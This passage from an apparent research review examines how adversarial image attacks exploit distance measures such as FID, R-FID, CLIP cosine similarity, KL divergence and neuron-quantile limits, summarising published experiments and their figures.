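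Collecting human ratings for full curves would cost about £6,450 for six attacks at five strengths each, at £215 per test. A cheaper plan is to draw the curves with automatic measures and collect human ratings only at two or three success rates that all the attacks can reach. Each point on an FID or FD curve should use the same number of images, so that changes in set size don't distort the curve.

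## What happens when an attack optimises against the distance

FID, cosine similarity and KL divergence become much weaker evidence of closeness once an attack uses them as a limit. The search then favours any image that scores well, even if it looks nothing like a clean photograph.

### A limit or a penalty

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, write the search for an adversarial image x′ as a constrained problem:

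minimize D(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = t

Here x is the source image, D a distance, C(x′) the label that the classifier gives to x′, and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. The colour values of x′ must also stay in the valid range. An attack with a budget turns the problem round. It fixes the largest acceptable distance, ε, and looks for the image within that distance that best fools the model:

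minimize f(x′, t) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The loss f falls as the classifier's answer moves towards t.

The first problem is hard to solve directly, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced its condition with a penalty in 2013:

minimize c₁ D(x, x′) + c₂ f(x′, t)

The weights c₁ and c₂ set how much the distance can grow for a given reduction in f. With both weights at 1, adding 2 units of distance improves the objective if it lowers f by more than 2. A penalty therefore discourages large distances but, unlike a budget, doesn't rule them out.

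### Limits on a set and limits on each image

The distance D is usually an Lp norm. FID has no value for a single image, so an attacker who uses it as D has to limit the FID of all the adversarial images together. This sets no useful limit on any one of them.

Suppose the extractor gives one feature with a variance of 1, the reference set consists of 1,000 source images, and the attack must keep the Fréchet distance at or below 0.1. If the attack leaves 999 images unchanged, it can move the remaining one by about 27 standard deviations, assuming that image's feature value starts at the mean. With 10,000 images, it can move one by about 86. Larger sets make FID more accurate, but they also allow larger changes to individual images.

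Cosine similarity and the KL divergence between colour histograms can limit how far each adversarial image moves from its source, because both are calculated for each pair of images. If every adversarial image must have a feature cosine of at least 0.95 to its source, no feature vector can turn more than about 18 degrees from the source's. The limit has to apply to each image, because the average can be high even when a few values are very low.

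FID is also harder to optimise. Changing one image alters the mean and covariance of the whole set, so the best change to that image depends on all the others. An attacker can avoid this by keeping each adversarial image's feature vector close to that of its clean source, since the average squared distance between paired vectors is an upper bound on FID.

### Why a good score can miss its purpose

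All these distances discard most of the information in an image. Inception turns a photograph of 150,528 colour values into 2,048 features. For very small changes, the network behaves almost like a linear function, so at least 148,480 independent directions of change leave the features practically the same. A small change in any of those directions has almost no effect on FID or feature cosine, whether or not a person would notice it.

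This loss of information matters less for images that nobody has selected by score. Photographs with similar content usually have similar features, and FID rose with every kind of visible damage that Heusel and colleagues tried. But they tested familiar damage such as noise and blur. An optimiser follows the gradient of the score and can produce patterns that no camera or ordinary editing tool would, because such patterns are often the quickest way to improve the score. Attacks on classifiers succeed for the same reason, and a similar search can find images whose features don't match their content.

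### Pushing FID up and down

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, showed that FID can fail in both directions. To raise it, they searched for a small change δ to each ImageNet photograph x that moved its Inception feature vector g(x) as far as possible:

maximize ‖g(x) − g(x + δ)‖, with no colour value changing by more than 0.01

If colour values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, less than a third of the usual 8/255. The unaltered photographs served as the reference set, so FID started at 0. The attack raised it to 7,929, although the photographs looked the same to a person. Even a limit of 0.005 gave an FID of 3,013.

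To lower FID, they started from random noise and gave each noise image z a reference photograph x to imitate:

minimize ‖g(z) − g(x)‖

After 100 gradient steps, the images still looked like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was only 1.05. The same method gave 9.94 on CIFAR-10.

Both objectives treat one image at a time, and neither includes FID. An attack can still control FID through them, because FID is calculated from the mean and covariance of the individual images' feature vectors. In the second experiment, each noise image closely matched the features of one reference photograph, so the noise set had nearly the same statistics as the reference set, including its sampling errors.

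Other comparisons based on the same features should fail too. The cosine similarity between each noise image's features and those of its photograph should be close to 1, and the MMD between the two sets should be close to zero. The experiment reports neither measure, but both inferences follow if the feature vectors are nearly the same.

Alfarra and colleagues warn that designers of image generators could improve their scores by adding invisible perturbations to their output. An attacker could probably do the same. After recolouring a wall, for example, the attacker could add a faint pattern that moves the Inception features back towards those of the source image. This would lower the FID while leaving the new colour visible. Alfarra and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their experiments show that very small pixel changes can move the features a long way.

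### Matching only the mean and covariance

Chen started with 512 noise images of 64 by 64 pixels and, without tying each one to a photograph, adjusted them together until their Inception features roughly matched the mean and covariance of an ImageNet reference set. The results were unrecognisable as pictures, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out photographs scored 58.6. A repeat on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise images and 76.0 for clean ones.

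The optimiser could adjust about 6.3 million colour values to match a mean and covariance that contain only about 2.1 million distinct numbers. This surplus doesn't guarantee a solution, but it helps explain why the images didn't have to look like photographs.

The two noise experiments exploit different weaknesses:

- **A fooled extractor:** in the experiment by Alfarra and colleagues, Inception gave noise nearly the same feature vectors as photographs. A better statistical test on those features would probably find little to detect.
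- **A two-moment summary:** Chen's noise images needed to match only the mean and covariance, so their features could still differ from those of photographs in other ways.

Chen's test, ZID, did find such a difference in the same Inception features. It gave the noise images a score of 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86, and none of 499 random shuffles of the labels produced a score as high as 17.2. KID did not detect the difference, and its estimates were close to zero for both sets. The extractor also contributed to the failure, because noise could produce features with the statistics of photographs.

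Chen fitted the noise images to the same reference set used to score them, which gave them an unfair advantage over the held-out photographs. The noise images could copy the sampling errors in that set, while the held-out photographs had different errors of their own. Scoring both against fresh photographs would remove this advantage, and the noise images might then no longer beat the held-out photographs. Chen points out that the fitting also makes the result of the shuffles only descriptive, not a valid p-value.

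### An extractor trained to resist perturbations

Alfarra and colleagues' R-FID addresses the first weakness by replacing the usual Inception network with one trained on perturbed images. At each training step, an attack alters the images to raise the network's loss, and the network learns to label the altered images correctly. The setting κ limits the L2 size of the alterations, so a higher κ means training against stronger attacks.

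They then repeated the attack that raises FID, this time on the features of the robust network. The table shows the resulting R-FID on ImageNet, which was zero before the attack.

| Largest change to a colour value | R-FID with κ = 64 | R-FID with κ = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | 293.8 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | 657.9 | 264.6 |

At 0.01, both scores are much smaller than the FID of 7,929, but that comparison exaggerates the improvement if the robust network's features have a smaller scale. A fairer comparison is with the R-FID of photographs with random noise added. With κ = 128, noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4 gave R-FIDs of 16.7 and 198.3. The attack at 0.01 therefore scored well below even mild noise, as it should.

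With a budget of 0.03, the attack scored 264.6, higher than the strongest noise, 0.4. That budget is slightly below the usual 8/255, whereas noise of 0.4 would badly damage a photograph if colour values run from 0 to 1. An attack that targets R-FID directly can therefore still make it rank slightly altered photographs as further from clean than badly damaged ones.

R-FID was much harder than FID to lower with noise images. When Alfarra and colleagues optimised noise images against the robust network, the R-FID was still 340, compared with an FID of 1.05 in the original experiment. A longer or better search might lower it, so one failed attack doesn't prove that noise can never score well.

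They also attacked FID indirectly by changing the input to StyleGANv2, a network that generates faces. This resembles the unrestricted attacks that alter a diffusion model's internal representation of a photograph. The FID of the generated faces rose from 2.65 to 31.68. In the same test with κ = 128, R-FID rose from 113.8 to 162.8, and the faces contained many more visible flaws.

R-FID rose by more points than FID (49 compared with 29), but its relative increase, which Alfarra and colleagues emphasize, was much smaller because it started far higher. That high starting value also makes R-FID hard to interpret. The unattacked faces looked convincing, yet their R-FID of 113.8 is not far below the 128.8 of ImageNet photographs with noise of 0.3.

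R-FID still has the second weakness, because Alfarra and colleagues changed the network but still compared only the mean and covariance of its features. An attack like Chen's could optimise images to match those of the robust features. It is an open question whether the resulting images would look like noise, since matching robust features may require more recognisable content.

### R-FID on counterfactual images

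In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used R-FID to judge counterfactual images, which are meant to explain a classifier's decision. The usual objective for making these images adds a distance from the source to a loss for the desired label, the same penalty form as an attack. They argue that the choice of distance determines whether the result is an explanation or an adversarial image.

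PCG uses a generator to build a path of images from the source to an example of the desired class. It keeps the path short, as measured in a robust network's feature space, then moves the end of the path back towards the source while keeping the new label. The table compares PCG with four earlier methods on animal images. Lower values are better in every column. The robust feature distance compares each edited image with its source.

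| Method | Distance that guides the search | Pixel L2 | Robust feature distance | FID | R-FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Pixels | 0.73 | 2.70 | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| VSGD | None | 1.49 | 2.90 | 23.5 | 46.7 |
| RSGD | Pixels, adjusted for the generator | 1.32 | 1.85 | 12.9 | 37.8 |
| RSGD-C | The classifier's features, adjusted for the generator | 1.45 | 1.75 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| PCG | Features of a robust network | 1.14 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

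REVISE penalizes pixel distance and has the lowest L2 distance, but its robust feature distance is almost nine times PCG's. Zaher and colleagues judged all the REVISE images they showed to be adversarial because the labels had changed without a meaningful change in the pictures.

The methods also differ more in R-FID than in FID. RSGD-C's FID is about 1.5 times PCG's, but its R-FID is about three times PCG's. Zaher and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods get good FIDs partly because their changes exploit weaknesses in ordinary networks.

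The comparison somewhat favours PCG, because PCG minimizes a distance in robust features and the last column reports another such distance. Zaher and colleagues reduced this problem by using a robust ResNet-50 to make the images and a robust Inception network to compute the robust feature distance. But two networks trained to resist perturbations may rely on similar features, so the size of PCG's lead is less certain than the fact that it leads.

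### Limits on cosine similarity

An attack can exploit the cosine similarity between image features, just as it can exploit FID. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximize the cosine between its CLIP features and those of a photograph. With standard CLIP, the result was noise. A version of CLIP trained to resist perturbations instead gave a recognizable reconstruction of the photograph's content, so maximizing its cosine came closer to making the images alike.

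They also tested whether CLIP cosines agree with human judgements of similarity. Each question shows a reference image and two others, and people have already chosen which of the two is more like the reference. The NIGHTS dataset contains synthetic images that differ in features such as pose and the number of objects, while BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions. The attack changed the reference image by up to 4/255 to make CLIP choose wrongly. The table shows how often the two versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 agreed with people.

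| Extractor | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS | BAPPS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |

On these tests, robust training improved agreement with people even without an attack. Under attack, standard CLIP was wrong every time. Robust CLIP still did well on NIGHTS, but on BAPPS it fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. BAPPS is probably the better guide for adversarial images because its questions concern distortions of a picture rather than changes to its subject.

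These results suggest that an attacker who had to keep each image's CLIP cosine above, say, 0.95 could still make a visible change by adding a pattern that preserves the CLIP features. The attacker would have to fool CLIP as well as the target model, which a robust version of CLIP should make harder. If the limit used the features of the attacked model itself, it would mainly restrict the attack's success. These are inferences, because Croce and colleagues didn't impose a cosine limit on an attack against another model.

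A limit on pixel cosine avoids the problem of fooled networks, but it permits some very visible changes, such as halving every pixel value. For the earlier example photograph, a raw cosine limit of 0.99 would also let the attack change every colour value by about 20 steps, provided the changes were unrelated to the picture. The attack could instead concentrate the same L2 distance in one place. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it could change every value in a square of about 35 by 35 pixels by half the brightness range.

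### Limits on KL divergence

Colour histograms ignore where the colours are, so under a KL limit an attack could rearrange pixels into a visible pattern at no cost.

An attack can also exploit wide bins. With eight bins per colour channel, each bin covers 32 steps on the 0–255 scale. Every colour value can move at least 16 steps in one direction without leaving its bin, so the attack can exceed the usual budget of 8/255 while the KL divergence stays at exactly zero. Narrower bins limit how far values can move, but they don't prevent the attack from rearranging pixels. These examples follow from the arithmetic of histograms, not from published attacks. A real attack would need a smoothed histogram or a search without gradients, because sharp bin edges leave almost no gradient to optimise with.

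There is direct evidence that attacks can control the KL divergence between a network's outputs. The Inception Score is the exponential of an average KL divergence. It compares the network's label probabilities for each image with the average probabilities over the whole set. Taking logarithms of Alfarra and colleagues' scores recovers the average divergence:

| Images | Inception Score | Average KL divergence, in nats |
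|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet photographs | 250.74 | 5.52 |
| The same photographs, changed by at most 0.01 | 2.88 | 1.06 |
| Optimised noise | 136.82 | 4.92 |

The attack lowered the photographs' score by making the network less confident about each one. It made noise score well by giving each noise image a random label and adjusting the pixels until the network assigned that label confidently. By this measure, the noise is much closer to clean photographs than the barely altered photographs are.

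A limit on the KL divergence between Gaussians fitted to two sets of features would probably have both of FID's weaknesses, since KL divergence would be computed from the same means and covariances.

### Limiting each neuron by its usual range

One alternative is to limit how much each of many internal values in a network can change. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, first tried giving every neuron in a layer the same limit, but the images were very noisy. The same change can matter a great deal to one neuron and hardly at all to another, and its importance also depends on the neuron's starting value.

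The solution, D2B, limits the change in each neuron's quantile, which is its rank among the values it takes on the training images. If a neuron's quantile on the source image is Q and the allowance is q, its quantile on the adversarial image must stay between Q − q and Q + q, with the range cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose a neuron's values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and q is 0.1. If the source image gives the neuron a value of 0, the attack may move it anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25. If the source value is 1.5, the attack may move it anywhere from 0.97 to the top of its range. The limit is looser at the extremes because the model is probably insensitive to changes there.

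Xu and colleagues enforce these limits with a penalty that grows steeply as a neuron approaches its bound. The penalty can use a different network from the one under attack, and they found that this worked best.

Their trials also show how an optimiser exploits changes that a limit doesn't cover. When they applied the limits just after a step that sets negative values to zero, the limits could miss large changes to values that stayed negative before that step. When they limited one branch of a network but not a shortcut around it, the images looked unnatural. Some images made with the full method contained checkerboard patterns, so Xu and colleagues added another penalty to smooth them out.

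Human viewers saw each adversarial image beside its source for five seconds and chose the one that looked unreal. A preference rate of 0.50 would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart. At one setting, D2B's images reached 0.43 against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.36 against a ResNet-152 trained to resist attacks, which they fooled 97% of the time. A pixel attack with a budget of about 5/255 had a similar preference rate but succeeded only 37% of the time.

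These figures are better evidence than a low quantile distance, because the attack can't optimise directly against human viewers. But five seconds is a short time, and people still identified the altered image more often than not.

### Learning which images count as close

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace the distance with a probability distribution. In their account, an attack draws images from the product of two distributions:

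p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′)

The victim distribution, p_vic, gives higher probability to images that the classifier assigns the wrong label t. The distance distribution, p_dis, gives higher probability to images close to the source. If p_vic is proportional to exp(−c₂ f) and p_dis to exp(−c₁ D), the negative logarithm of their product is c₁ D + c₂ f plus a constant, which is the penalty form of the attack. If D is the squared L2 distance, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the source image.

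A Gaussian treats all pixel changes of the same L2 size as equally acceptable. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a generative model, which can learn that some large changes are harmless. They train the model in one of two ways:

- **Chosen transformations:** the researcher picks changes that seem to preserve an image's meaning, such as rotation, scaling and mild distortion. The model learns from many transformed copies of the source.
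- **Fine-tuning:** a diffusion model that has already learned from many photographs trains further on the source image. It then generates variations on that image.

With the first method, the researcher decides which changes preserve meaning, a choice Zhang and colleagues call subjective. The choice can also be wrong, since a small rotation leaves a handwritten 6 readable but half a turn makes it a 9. With fine-tuning, the decision depends on the diffusion model's original training data and on how far the fine-tuning goes, so it is harder to inspect.

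They tested the first method on MNIST digits, setting each attack's strength so that people could still recognize about 90% of the original digits. Their attack fooled a robust classifier every time, partly because they discarded failed samples, while an ordinary PGD attack succeeded 25.3% of the time. On ImageNet, they used fine-tuning and showed people each adversarial image beside its source. Viewers mistook the source for the altered image 25% to 31% of the time, depending on the attack's strength, compared with 2.6% for Natural Color Fool (NCF). Their method, AdvPP, had the best human ratings of the six attacks in the SCOOTER study, but clean photographs were rated much higher.

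### Where KL divergence enters

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) widens the distance distribution to cover a concept, such as a particular corgi, rather than a single image. The user supplies several pictures of the dog, image generators add more poses and backgrounds, and a diffusion model learns from the whole collection. The attack can then create a new picture of the corgi instead of altering an existing one. The user defines the concept by choosing the pictures, although the generators also influence the result.

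The paper uses KL divergence to compare the victim and distance distributions, not to limit how far an adversarial image may be from a clean one. Suppose the distance distribution is proportional to exp(−β D), so that a smaller β makes it wider. The rate at which KL(p_vic‖p_dis) changes with β is

(average D under p_vic) − (average D under p_dis)

Images from the victim distribution are normally further from the source or concept, so this difference is positive. Widening the distance distribution therefore lowers the KL divergence. For example, if the victim distribution is a Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 1, and the distance distribution has mean 0, increasing the distance distribution's standard deviation from 1 to 2 lowers the divergence from 8.0 to 2.3 nats.

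A low value here means the attack has an easier task, because more of the images it counts as close also fool the classifier. It doesn't mean the adversarial images look more like clean ones. In this example, the divergence fell only because the definition of "close" became looser.

In the experiments, using a whole concept instead of one image lowered the estimated KL divergence for every concept tested. But the experiments measured KL(p_dis‖p_vic), which reverses the order in the theorem, so they support the general idea without testing the theorem itself.

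The paper also reports CLIP cosine similarity and similarity scores from a user study. The table includes two versions of the concept attack. Both draw ten samples for each pair of concept and target label and first look for those where the target label ranks highest. If several tie, the conservative version keeps the one with the lowest probability for that label, and the aggressive version keeps the one with the highest.

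| Attack | CLIP cosine | User-study score |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 0.873 | 0.186 |
| Single-image version of the diffusion method | 0.858 | 0.804 |
| Concept attack, conservative | 0.828 | 0.965 |
| DiffAttack | 0.809 | 0.758 |
| Concept attack, aggressive | 0.804 | 0.881 |
| ACA | 0.786 | 0.281 |

NCF has the highest CLIP cosine and the lowest user score. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.14, so CLIP cosine barely predicts the users' ranking in this small comparison. A new pose or background can lower the cosine even when the corgi is still easy to recognize, which puts the concept attack at a disadvantage.

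The two concept attacks draw from the same distribution and differ only in how they break ties. The user score fell from 0.965 to 0.881 when the samples were chosen for fooling the classifier most confidently. Picking the best of ten samples is only mild optimisation, but here it favoured images that people found less faithful to the concept.
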